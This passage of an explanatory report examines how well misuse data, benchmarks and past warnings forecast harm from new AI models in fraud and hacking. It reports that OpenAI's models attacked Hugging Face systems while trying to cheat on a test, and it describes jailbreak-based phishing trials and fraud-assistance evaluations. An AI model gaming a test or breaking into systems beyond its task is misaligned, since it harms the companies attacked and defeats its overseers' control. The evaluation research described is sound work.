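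The second number is an extrapolation, since AISI fitted its curve to models released before February and warns that the curve is not a prediction. Actual growth may have been faster, because Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend. They solved the longest tasks so reliably that AISI could no longer measure their limits well, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limited how much text the models could process on each task, because without that limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a result.

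AISI has since moved on to harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, though with their safeguards switched off. This result is hard to turn into a doubling time, but it doesn't suggest that progress slowed after April.

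Harm has grown far more slowly than these capabilities. If the length of hacking task that a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Between 2024 and 2025, losses reported to the FBI rose by 26%, and ransomware complaints rose by 14%. It would be a serious mistake to estimate current losses by multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 10 or 16.

A model's results on hacking tests might not match its effect on crime, for several reasons. AISI's simulated company networks had no one defending them when it made these estimates. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill matters less in cybercrime than outsiders think, and that criminals spend much of their effort on routine administration, finding customers and getting the money out. A model that is ten times better at hacking may not help much with those tasks. Hacking tests are also a very poor guide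 to romance fraud, which requires holding a conversation rather than breaking into a network.

The calculation still gives a rough measure of how much the new model differs from the ones criminals were using when the complaints came in. The bigger that difference, the more a forecaster relies on the bridging assumption that criminals will use the new model in much the same way. For hacking, the difference is very large. It may be smaller for fraud, but AISI's tests can't show whether it is.

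### Other sources of figures

Some other sources publish sooner than the FBI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also collects reports from consumers, usually publishes its annual totals in about March, a few weeks before the FBI. Its figures are broadly similar. AARP, an organization for older Americans, lists the FTC's total for investment scams in 2025 as $7.9 billion, compared with the FBI's $8.6 billion. The two totals cannot be added together because some victims report to both agencies.

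Britain has two sources that don't depend on victims going to the police. UK Finance, a trade association, collects figures from banks. It usually publishes annual figures in late spring and figures for the first half of the year in the autumn. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a large sample of people whether they have experienced a crime in the past twelve months. It picks up many crimes that the victims never reported, but it misses frauds that the victims haven't recognized.

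The average crime in the survey's annual estimate is usually about sixteen months old when the results are published. Interviews take place over a year, so the average interview is six months old when the year ends. The average crime happened about six months before the interview, and the results usually appear around four months after the end of the year.

AI developers publish their own figures on misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered nine months of disrupted operations, so the average case was probably about five months old. Developers can also analyze the accounts they ban, as Anthropic has done.

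| Source | What it is based on | Approximate average age at publication | Identifies the AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints from victims | 9 months | No |
| FTC | Reports from consumers | 8 months | No |
| UK Finance, annual | Banks' records | 11 months | No |
| UK Finance, half-year | Banks' records | 6 to 7 months | No |
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | Interviews with the public | 16 months | No |
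| Anthropic's misuse report | Cases the company chose to describe | 5 months | Yes, for its own models |

None of these sources is clearly the best for a release decision. A developer can identify the model fairly soon but usually can't see the losses. The official sources cover far more people and record the losses, but they don't show which model was used or, in most cases, whether any model was used. Of the official sources, the crime survey is the best at capturing unreported crime, but it is also the slowest.

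To find out what harm its last model contributed to, a company has to combine its own records with someone else's data on losses. This is difficult because the victim knows the swindler's false name and bank details, but the developer has only an account and a series of prompts.

### Which delays could be shorter

The wait between a complaint and the published total is the easiest to reduce. The FBI receives almost 3,000 complaints a day and already acts on some of them immediately. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri complained after sending more than $1.3 million to a swindler, and FBI staff had the receiving account frozen. The next month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank recalled it. The FBI put the first complaint to use within about a month,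 but it did not appear in the published annual total until more than a year after the FBI received it.

If the FBI published monthly counts a month after each month ended, the average complaint would be about six weeks old at publication instead of nine months. The FBI received about 1,860 AI-related complaints a month on average in 2025, enough to make monthly counts worthwhile. These counts would be less reliable, because analysts would have less time to review complaints and correct the losses, and the FBI warns that even its annual statistics can change later. A developer might still prefer a rough figure from September to a more careful one from the year before.

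Agencies can also describe a new kind of crime before they are ready to count it. The FBI warned the public about criminals' use of generative AI in December 2024, sixteen months before it published its first count. Developers can learn from such a warning which uses to test for, but not how common those uses are.

Better reporting could also shorten the time victims take to notice fraud, but probably by less. In Operation Level Up, investigators found some victims before they realized they were being defrauded, and the FBI estimates that the operation saved the people it contacted in 2025 about $226 million. But it reached 3,780 people in a year when the FBI received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, and finding victims this way takes a lot of work. Banks may help more people by questioning unusual payments, and might record the attempted fraud at the same time.

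Recording more about how a crime happened would also help. The FBI could separate complaints in which the scammer apparently used AI from those in which AI was only part of the sales pitch. Victims have no way of knowing which model was involved, but investigators who seize a gang's computers might find out, and so might a developer if the police sent it the messages.

No reporting system can shorten the time that criminals take to adopt a model or to carry out a long fraud. Suppose the FBI had published monthly counts in 2026. In early November, Anthropic could have looked at complaints from September, which would have been much more useful than figures from 2025. By September, Fable 5 had been back on the market for two months, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month. But the victim of a romance fraud that began in July with Fable 5's help might well still have been sending money in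 September. Even if every victim had complained within an hour of the crime, the newest figures on November 9 would have covered only crimes that people committed without Fable 5.2.

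## How well the past has predicted the next model's harm

The age of harm figures matters less if little changes from one model to the next. A developer could then use last year's fraud complaints to estimate the next model's harm, much as a transport planner uses last year's road deaths. By late 2026, there was some history to check this assumption against. Researchers had tracked how criminals' use of AI changed and how steadily models improved, and enough time had passed to see whether several well-known warnings would come true.

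### What 832 banned accounts did

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, comes close to testing the bridging assumption directly. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarizes what each account had done with Claude and matches that activity to ATT&CK, the nonprofit MITRE's catalog of attackers' techniques. The result is 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, from writing malware to copying files out of a victim's network.

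They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. Analysts more often multiply such factors, but that would give a score of zero to an attacker with working malware and no known victim. Because the ratings are added, the score shows how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

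The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, but the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. A forecaster who expected the second half to resemble the first would have badly underestimated that share, despite predicting the median correctly.

The techniques changed only a little compared with the ratings. Observations of attackers building tools such as malware fell by 12% and observations of phishing fell by 8.6%, while attempts to list the accounts on a network, which usually mean the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%. The ratings may have changed more partly because they come in bands. If many accounts scored just below the line for medium risk, a slight rise in their scores would have moved many of them across it.

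The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had the highest risk score, 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median, but several low-risk accounts used even more. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide what to do next. ATT&CK has no category for this, so an analyst who counted only the techniques in the catalog would have missed the change.

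A few attackers may do most of the damage, which would make total harm hard to forecast from typical behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 831 accounts each cause $1,000 of harm and one causes $10 million. That one account causes 92% of the total, so the median account's stable habits are almost no help in predicting next year's total.

The study is limited to one company's models and to accounts whose activity the researchers could describe in enough detail. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. Including fewer low-risk accounts in the second half could even produce the whole rise. If the first half had 33 riskier accounts and 67 low-risk ones, and the second half had the same 33 but only 26 low-risk ones, the riskier share would go from 33% to 56% although no criminal had become more dangerous. More than half of the low-risk accounts would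 have to drop out, which seems like a lot, but a smaller drop could explain part of the rise.

The study also compares two halves of a year rather than two models, and it ends before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Guru and colleagues nonetheless offer it as a guide to how attackers are likely to misuse more capable models in the near future. That may be reasonable for the typical attacker, but the study's results give less reason to expect it to work for the most dangerous attackers.

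### How steadily the models have improved

A forecaster can also assume that each new model will improve on the last by about as much as earlier models did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides a way to test this assumption for hacking ability. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index.

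Averaging the scores would not have worked, because developers run different tests on their models and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch's general method, which it adapted for hacking, estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test at the same time. It looks for the values that best fit all the known scores, using a relationship of roughly this form:

expected score = *S*(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the test))

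*S* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model far below a test's difficulty scores close to zero and one far above it scores close to the maximum, so a test separates two models well only if its difficulty is near their level. For example, two models might score 97% and 98% on an easy test but 30% and 60% on a hard one.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good as Mythos Preview on several older benchmarks, partly because both scored near the maximum. Some of the comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Newer and harder tests then showed a considerable difference between the two models. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, a model tries to use 898 real software flaws to run its own code on a target. Its creators thought that only 60–70% of the flaws allowed this, so Epoch AI treated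 65% as a perfect score.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the index from early 2025 onward and estimated when the line would reach each model's level. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Someone who relied on the trend would have expected a model at Mythos Preview's level in early November 2026, but it arrived in early April.

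Anyone who planned defenses around the expected date would have had seven months less to prepare, and the forecasts for both models erred in this direction. Such an error matters much less for the developer's own forecast on release day, because the developer can test the finished model.

### Finding flaws and paying to find them

The index mostly measures how well a model exploits a flaw that someone has already described, but an attacker also has to find one. For example, an attacker might read a program's code to find a line that could corrupt the computer's memory, then work out the exact input that corrupts it in a way that makes the computer run the attacker's code.

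Epoch AI considered the jump in exploitation unambiguous. It was much less sure about finding flaws, because every benchmark that measured this was too easy for the best models, so it looked at the public register of software flaws, known as CVEs. At 21 large software organizations, the number of new flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI (2026) later counted about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, roughly five times the highest month before Mythos Preview.

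Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives figures for all organizations that report to the register:

| Period | New flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | about 1,630 |
| February 2026 | 1,905 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 |

The count had already jumped in March, the month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Anthropic and others were using the model by then, which may explain some of the jump. But Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, which tracks a slightly different group of companies, shows a rise already under way in February. Poleg also points out that such counts measure how much companies disclose, not how insecure their products are.

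The main rival explanation is increased spending. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI started a similar program in May. If organizations spent five times as much on searching and found as many flaws per dollar as before, the count would rise about fivefold without any improvement in the models. In practice, a fivefold increase might take more than five times the money, since the easiest flaws are found first. TechRadar's *After one month, most partners have each found hundreds* mentions critics who attribute the results to massive computing power and well-designed workflows rather than better reasoning by the model.

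AISLE, a security startup, claims that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked software tool, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in the model's reports. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found problems better than earlier tools. That may mean earlier AI tools were already very good, as Epoch AI suggests, or that curl had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious than in finding flaws.

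The register is also hard to use for forecasting harm because it lists flaws that people have reported, usually so that someone can fix them. A fivefold rise in listed flaws might mean more crime, because attackers have five times as many ways in, or less crime, because defenders are closing holes that attackers would otherwise have found later.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 is probably the best-known early warning about a language model. The company feared that people would use the model to produce misinformation, among other things, so it released four sizes one after another, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the purpose was to allow time to study risks and benefits between releases.

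OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But when OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it couldn't know about every threat.

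People often cite this as a false alarm, and for GPT-2 it mostly was. But the finding came out on the same day as the largest model, so it could only describe the smaller ones. To apply it to the new model, OpenAI needed a bridging assumption. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found the text from each size, on a scale of 10:

| Size of GPT-2 | Credibility score |
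|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

OpenAI wrote that the small last increase in credibility made it more inclined to release the model. In effect, it assumed that slightly more credible text would lead to only slightly more misuse. This turned out well, though a scammer might care more about the price or speed of producing text than about its credibility.

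OpenAI also predicted that misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent. Complaints to the FBI and the accounts Anthropic has banned suggest that this was correct. So the warning was too early for the model it was about but roughly right for that model's successors.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release at the time but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the release by saying that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that, without any, OpenAI had to generate its own evidence.

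Fear of AI misinformation returned before the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said that AI was making them worse. To check the outcome, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

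Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some candidates had used AI to translate a speech, and one who had lost his voice to laryngitis had used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated what it would have cost to make similar material without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. The estimate never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cited the News Literacy Project, which found that ordinary edited or mislabeled media had appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election.

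Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted something like this. They argued that the hard part of an influence operation has always been getting people to see and believe false content, rather than making it, and that AI helps little with this. Their prediction held up well, although they assessed it themselves. They also note that 78 cases is surprisingly few for a year of elections, so the database may have missed some. It would not include a deepfake that fooled everyone, including the fact-checkers.

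The best-known case was a phone call to voters in New Hampshire with a fake version of President Biden's voice. According to PolitiFact, the man who made the recording needed 20 minutes and $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody tried it again. Perhaps the call didn't work very well, or perhaps the punishment deterred others. PolitiFact also quotes a researcher who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties, a harm that a count of deceived voters would not include.

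*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for why deepfakes stayed rare. It found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious or flattering, because hidden attacks could bring them legal trouble or damage their reputations. This explanation leads to a different forecast than one based on cost and distribution. If the fear of being caught kept deepfakes rare, they could become common in a country where nobody enforces the rules, even if spreading them is as hard as ever. A forecaster who correctly predicted few deepfakes, but for the wrong reason, might not discover the mistake until a later forecast failed.

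Even if fears of election deepfakes were exaggerated, that is weak evidence that fears of AI fraud are too. Four of the 78 cases in the election record were financial scams with fake videos of politicians, and Kapoor and Narayanan set these aside because scams work differently. Voters have firm views and hear from many sources, but a scammer might need only a more convincing video.

### GPT-5.5 and "Black October"

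OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public. Sceptics soon concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and no cyber catastrophe had followed.

The quiet launch of GPT-5.5 counts against anyone who thought that a model at this level would cause a disaster within weeks. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 did much worse than Mythos Preview on the harder tests. Epoch AI discussed the argument on June 11, seven weeks after the launch, which was too early for most of any harm criminals had done with the model to appear in published figures. The sceptics had mostly inferred the failed prediction from the general alarm, and Epoch AI names no one who gave a probability or a date for a catastrophe after GPT-5.5.

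Alarm was much greater in October, after researchers used AI to work out how to exploit two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, and take over servers that ran it. The PHP Foundation released emergency fixes on October 21. Governments and companies took sites offline while they installed them, and security experts began to call the month "Black October". In *Die KI-Hackingwelle, verständlich erklärt*, Reinboth lists Europe's largest port, the Metropolitan Police in London and Japan's largest bank among the hundreds of organizations affected. He attributes the disruption to fear of a hack rather than an actual one.

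Reports over the next nine days were confusing. On October 22, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A week later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described six successful attacks that one security firm had seen and a campaign against firewalls that another had uncovered. The attackers in that campaign, whom the second firm believed to be Chinese, had narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets and broken into 24, two of which appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported another break-in, at a European government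 body, with signs that the attackers had used AI agents.

Arghire (2026) reported on October 30, in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, that more than 22.6 million exposed systems might be vulnerable. Only a few dozen break-ins are known, far fewer than in the mass attack that people had feared. But that count doesn't distinguish a hobbyist's blog from a government network, and the attackers seem to have cared mostly about targets like the government network. In the firewall campaign, they installed a backdoor on 22 of the 24 devices but otherwise left those alone and concentrated on the two that interested them.

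The security journalist Zack Whittaker admitted that he had expected a wave of mass hacks. In *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), he gives two main reasons why it did not come: the large web hosts had received the fixes before the public did, and the flaws were hard to exploit. These reasons have different implications for the next warning. If the early fixes prevented the attacks, the danger was real and the alarm was useful, but if the flaws were too difficult for most attackers, the danger was smaller than people thought. Both explanations are probably partly true. More than a month later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

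A similar warning in July had ended very differently. The security company Searchlight Cyber disclosed a way to take over sites that run WordPress, the popular publishing software. Within two days, according to Searchlight Cyber, attackers were exploiting the flaw on a massive scale around the world. The company sells early protection against such flaws, so it has a reason to stress the speed. But F5 Labs also observed the attacks within days, and Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) describes attackers giving themselves administrator accounts on their victims' sites. Anyone who based a forecast for October on what happened in July would have wrongly predicted mass exploitation.

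### Underestimates

Predictions have both overestimated and underestimated harm. The best-known errors are false alarms, which may give the impression that people usually expect too much harm.

The PHP flaws are an example of both. Whittaker writes that researchers found them in 2024 and judged that nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers left them alone. Ferreira (2026) also reports, in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, that the maintainers had known for two years. The judgment may have been correct given the tools of 2024. It failed because it depended on what attackers could do at the time, and two years later researchers with AI could do more.

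Nothing in the record of past harms was comparable to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models chained together at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems while trying to cheat on a test. According to Epoch AI, expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out an attack like this, so people who followed them had some warning. Anyone reassured by the uneventful launch of GPT-5.5 in April was relying on the harm record, which was less informative than those assessments and benchmarks.

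Some sceptics said in advance what would change their minds. On May 12, Barracuda's *The Mythos Hype Index* (2026) noted that AI had not yet visibly changed the number of recorded flaws (CVEs), and listed the signs that the company, which sells security products, would watch for. One was a sustained departure from past CVE growth. By November, the monthly number of severe CVEs was almost five times the 2025 average, which must count as such a departure. Barracuda was not exactly wrong in May, since it described the data it had and suggested practical reasons why they might lag behind. But a reader who took the lack of visible change as a forecast would have been surprised within weeks.

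In this small group of cases, people tended to expect too much harm too soon and to underestimate how much models' capabilities would improve. This pattern is limited evidence because the cases are all famous, which leaves out warnings that were forgotten or that came true without much attention. Some of the forecasts that look like overestimates may also have only been early, since a capability always appears before criminals have learned to use it.

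### Why the record is hard to score

Forecasts of AI harm lack the advantages of weather forecasts, which are scored every day. Weather forecasters state a probability of rain, they can see whether it rained, and people's precautions don't affect the weather.

A warning can lead people to fix the problem, in which case the harm doesn't occur and the forecast looks wrong. Scribner (2026) writes in *Black October* that defenders and AI companies had warned for months of a coming season of cyber emergencies, and had worked during that time to secure some of the obscure software that the internet depends on. No harm follows a false alarm either, so telling an effective warning from a false alarm requires knowing what would have happened to the same systems without the warning.

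Many predictions are also too vague to be proved wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, recounts that shortly before the PHP flaws became public, many people at a small conference predicted that the internet would become a severely hostile place within 6 to 12 months. That prediction has a deadline, between April and October 2027, but there is no agreed way to tell whether it has come true. Other warnings have no deadline. Heer (2026), in *A.I. Has Made It Easy to Brute Force the Internet*, reports a remark by the cryptographer Matthew Green that the whole internet is "dry tinder" and that only teenagers' failure to find the matches has kept it from burning. The remark describes a weakness, but no event in the next year would clearly prove it right or wrong.

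Even precise forecasts need many cases before a score means much. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose three forecasters had each given a probability of mass exploitation within a week for the WordPress flaw and then for the PHP flaws. Their probabilities are invented, but the outcomes are the real ones:

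| Forecaster | Probability both times | Score for WordPress (it happened) | Score for PHP (it didn't) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Undecided | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sceptical | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The alarmed forecaster and the sceptical one get the same score, and the forecaster who claimed to know nothing scores better than both. Two cases are too few to show whose view of AI and hacking is better.

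The most severe net-new harms have not happened. No one has made a biological weapon with a model's help and killed thousands of people, so forecasters who gave this a low probability score well, and those who gave the lowest probability score best. That doesn't show that the higher estimates were wrong. If each of 20 releases carried an independent 5% chance of a catastrophe, there would be a 36% chance that none of them caused one. People who warned of a 5% risk would by then have a reputation for false alarms, even though 20 releases without a catastrophe would be consistent with their forecast.

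Forecasts of added harm are even harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. Counting the frauds that follow a release can test a forecast of their total number, but not directly a forecast of how many the release caused.

### What a forecast would have to state

Some of these difficulties would shrink if developers wrote forecasts that others could check. In August 2019, OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 could change its plan to release the largest version, but it didn't say how much misuse would be enough. In *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, the security company Sonatype offered a more specific test, of Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of flaws. Sonatype reasoned that if the claim was accurate, the number of confirmed AI-discovered CVEs would have to rise about fiftyfold, and that otherwise the claim was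 inflated.

A forecast for a release decision might look like this, with invented numbers. If the developer releases the model to the public on January 15 with its current safeguards, there is an 80% chance that the FBI will record 30,000 to 50,000 AI-related complaints that year. If the developer withholds the model and competitors proceed as planned, the 80% range is 28,000 to 46,000.

This forecast includes who gets the model and when, what will be counted, who will count it, the period covered, the level of confidence, and the comparison needed to measure added harm. A single result would still reveal little, because the middle of the first range is only 3,000 complaints above the middle of the second, while each range is at least 18,000 wide. A result of 40,000 would fit both, so the developer would learn whether its understanding of fraud was roughly right but not whether the model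 had made fraud worse. To learn that, it would need more direct evidence, such as how often the scammers it banned had used the new model for something the old one could not do.

The forecast should also state which edition of the figures will be used to judge it. Epoch AI first calculated that severe flaws at the 21 organizations had risen in June to more than 3.5 times the previous record. Later corrections to the register raised that record from about 440 to about 490, so the June figure was only roughly 3.2 times the record. A forecast of at least 3.5 times would have been right in July but wrong by August. The FBI's figures can change in the same way.

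A warning is easier to judge afterward if it states its conditions. A forecaster might have said on October 20 that attackers would break into more than 100,000 websites within two weeks if fewer than half of the large web hosts had installed the fixes by the time the flaws became public. If most hosts had installed them, the forecast would not apply, and nobody would need to argue about whether it failed. Forecasters can also use conditions as excuses, so they have to write them before the event and keep the list short.

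For a harm that has never happened, the forecast can cover events that would probably come first. A developer worried about weapons might predict how many accounts it will ban in the next year for serious attempts to get help with a pathogen, or how many orders DNA manufacturers will refuse as dangerous. These events happen often enough to score the forecast within a year or two, but using them to estimate the risk of an attack requires a separate bridging assumption.

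A developer that made one such forecast per release would need many releases to test its judgment. An 80% range should contain the true figure about four times in five, and three forecasts are too few to check that. The developer can get dozens of forecasts from one model by making a separate one for each kind of misuse. OpenAI's researchers did something similar with their 20 forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehavior. The same method could work for types of fraud that a developer already tracks in its own accounts, starting with its next model.

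## What pre-release tests show for fraud, hacking and biology

A developer can test a finished model before releasing it, so its forecast doesn't have to rely entirely on the record of past harms, whose main weakness is that it describes other models. But researchers can't ethically run a test all the way to the harm, such as by emptying someone's savings account or making a dangerous virus. They stop at an earlier step, so a forecaster still needs a bridging assumption to link the test result to the harm.

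If fraud tests measure something much closer to the harm than biology tests do, then on release day a developer knows more about amplified harms like fraud than about biological harms, even though the new model has no track record. Researchers have published enough tests to roughly compare fraud, hacking and biology.

### Advice for swindlers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which estimated how fast hacking ability is growing, has also tested models on fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to trick an employee into sending money. The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two requests for each stage. Police and policy experts checked that the scenarios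 were realistic. The researchers then varied the type of criminal, the wording and the model settings, and ran 1,674 series of twelve requests across fourteen models, a total of 20,088 evaluations.

Another language model gave each answer two scores from 1 to 6, one for how ready it was to use in a crime and one for how much it improved on a web search.

| Score | Ready to use in a crime | Better than a web search |
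|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (a refusal or generic information) | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 (a rough draft, or some research time saved) | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| 4 or more (usable at once, or detailed guidance) | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| 4 or more, models without safeguards only | 22.5% | 10.7% |

The last row covers two models that someone had retrained to remove their safeguards. The overall figures include these two models, but they probably made up only about 6% of the evaluations, because the researchers tested half of the other models in several settings. If so, about 4.4% of the other models' answers were ready to use.

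These scores seem to depend more on a model's safeguards than on its ability. The most usable answers came from one of the two altered models, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The least usable came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable models in the study. Mai and colleagues saw no clear tendency for larger or newer models to score higher.

Before releasing a hosted model, a developer can use a test like this to check whether its safeguards stop ordinary criminal requests. It can't conclude from a low score that the model would be of little use to someone who got past the safeguards, because the researchers tried only simple ways of getting past them. For a model with open weights, the scores of the altered models are probably a better guide.

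The study also measures only one kind of help, the information that models provide, and Mai and colleagues limit their conclusion to that. A lone beginner may want advice on how to run a romance scam, but organized gangs already have scripts and training. They could use a model to hold hundreds of conversations at once. Mai and colleagues tested only text, although they note that much of the reported fraud with AI involves fake images and video. They also relied on experts to judge what a web search would turn up instead of having people search, so the second scale is only a rough measure of uplift.

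They also note that incident reports rarely record which model a criminal used or how well existing defenses worked. This makes the test hard to check, even though fraud is common and people report a lot of it. To find out whether models that score 3 lead to more fraud than models that score 2, a researcher would need to know how much fraud criminals had committed with each model, which the official figures don't include.

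### From a click to a loss

To find out whether a model's messages work, researchers have to send them to people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers, mostly students and others connected to universities, who thought they had signed up for marketing emails. It randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four kinds of phishing email and counted clicks on the link. The AI system, built mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, looked up each person online and wrote to them about their own interests.

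An earlier trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), had made a similar comparison with older models:

| Who wrote the email | Clicks in the 2023 trial | Clicks in the 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (generic phishing) | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI | 30–44% | 54% |
| People using expert methods | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human input | 43–81% | 56% |

In about a year, AI went from well behind the experts to level with them. Some of this change may come from differences between the trials. The experts' rate was at least 15 points lower in 2024 than in the earlier trial, and they are unlikely to have become that much worse at phishing. Each group in 2024 also had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the 54% figure is roughly 20 points.

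In the 2024 trial, AI did no better than experts, so a skilled swindler would gain mainly by saving work. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for someone with many targets. Much of that gain would come from sending more emails, which the trial couldn't measure because the researchers chose how many to send. The trial therefore helps estimate the success rate in the formula for harm, but the number of attempts is still a matter of judgment.

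Even the success rate is an incomplete measure of harm, because not everyone who clicks loses money. In the trial, 12% of people clicked on the clumsy email and 54% on the convincing one. As an invented example, suppose that 3 of every 100 recipients paid after the clumsy email and 6 after the convincing one. Clicks would rise 4.5-fold, but the number of people who lose money would only double, because the convincing email would also attract cautious people who stop when asked for money.

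Students are not typical fraud victims either. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of 108 older volunteers in California, or 11%, clicked on a link in AI-written phishing emails. This is far below the 54% in the earlier trial, but it doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful, and the example email published was a general offer of free coffee. No comparison group received emails written by people, so the 11% doesn't measure what AI adds.

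The trial is also too small to show which company's models are most dangerous. Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's models led to clicks, compared with none of the 33 from OpenAI's. But if every model had the overall success rate of about 4.5% per email, 33 emails would still produce no clicks 22% of the time.

One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the payment. A trial that ends with a click cannot measure how often banks prevent losses in this way.

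### A week with two strangers

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of romance fraud, reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They first interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam compounds, most of them trafficking victims. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found targets and won their trust by text message. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

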